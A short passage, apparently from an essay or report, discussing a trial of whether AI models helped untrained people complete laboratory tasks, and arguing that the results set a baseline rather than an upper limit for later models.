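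For these newer models, the trial is useful mainly as a baseline. It shows that untrained people with a good laboratory and the internet occasionally succeed without AI, and that test scores can greatly overstate practical help. It doesn't set an upper limit on how much later models could help, since they may make fewer of the errors that held participants back. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, so a better model could in principle raise the success rate almost twentyfold.
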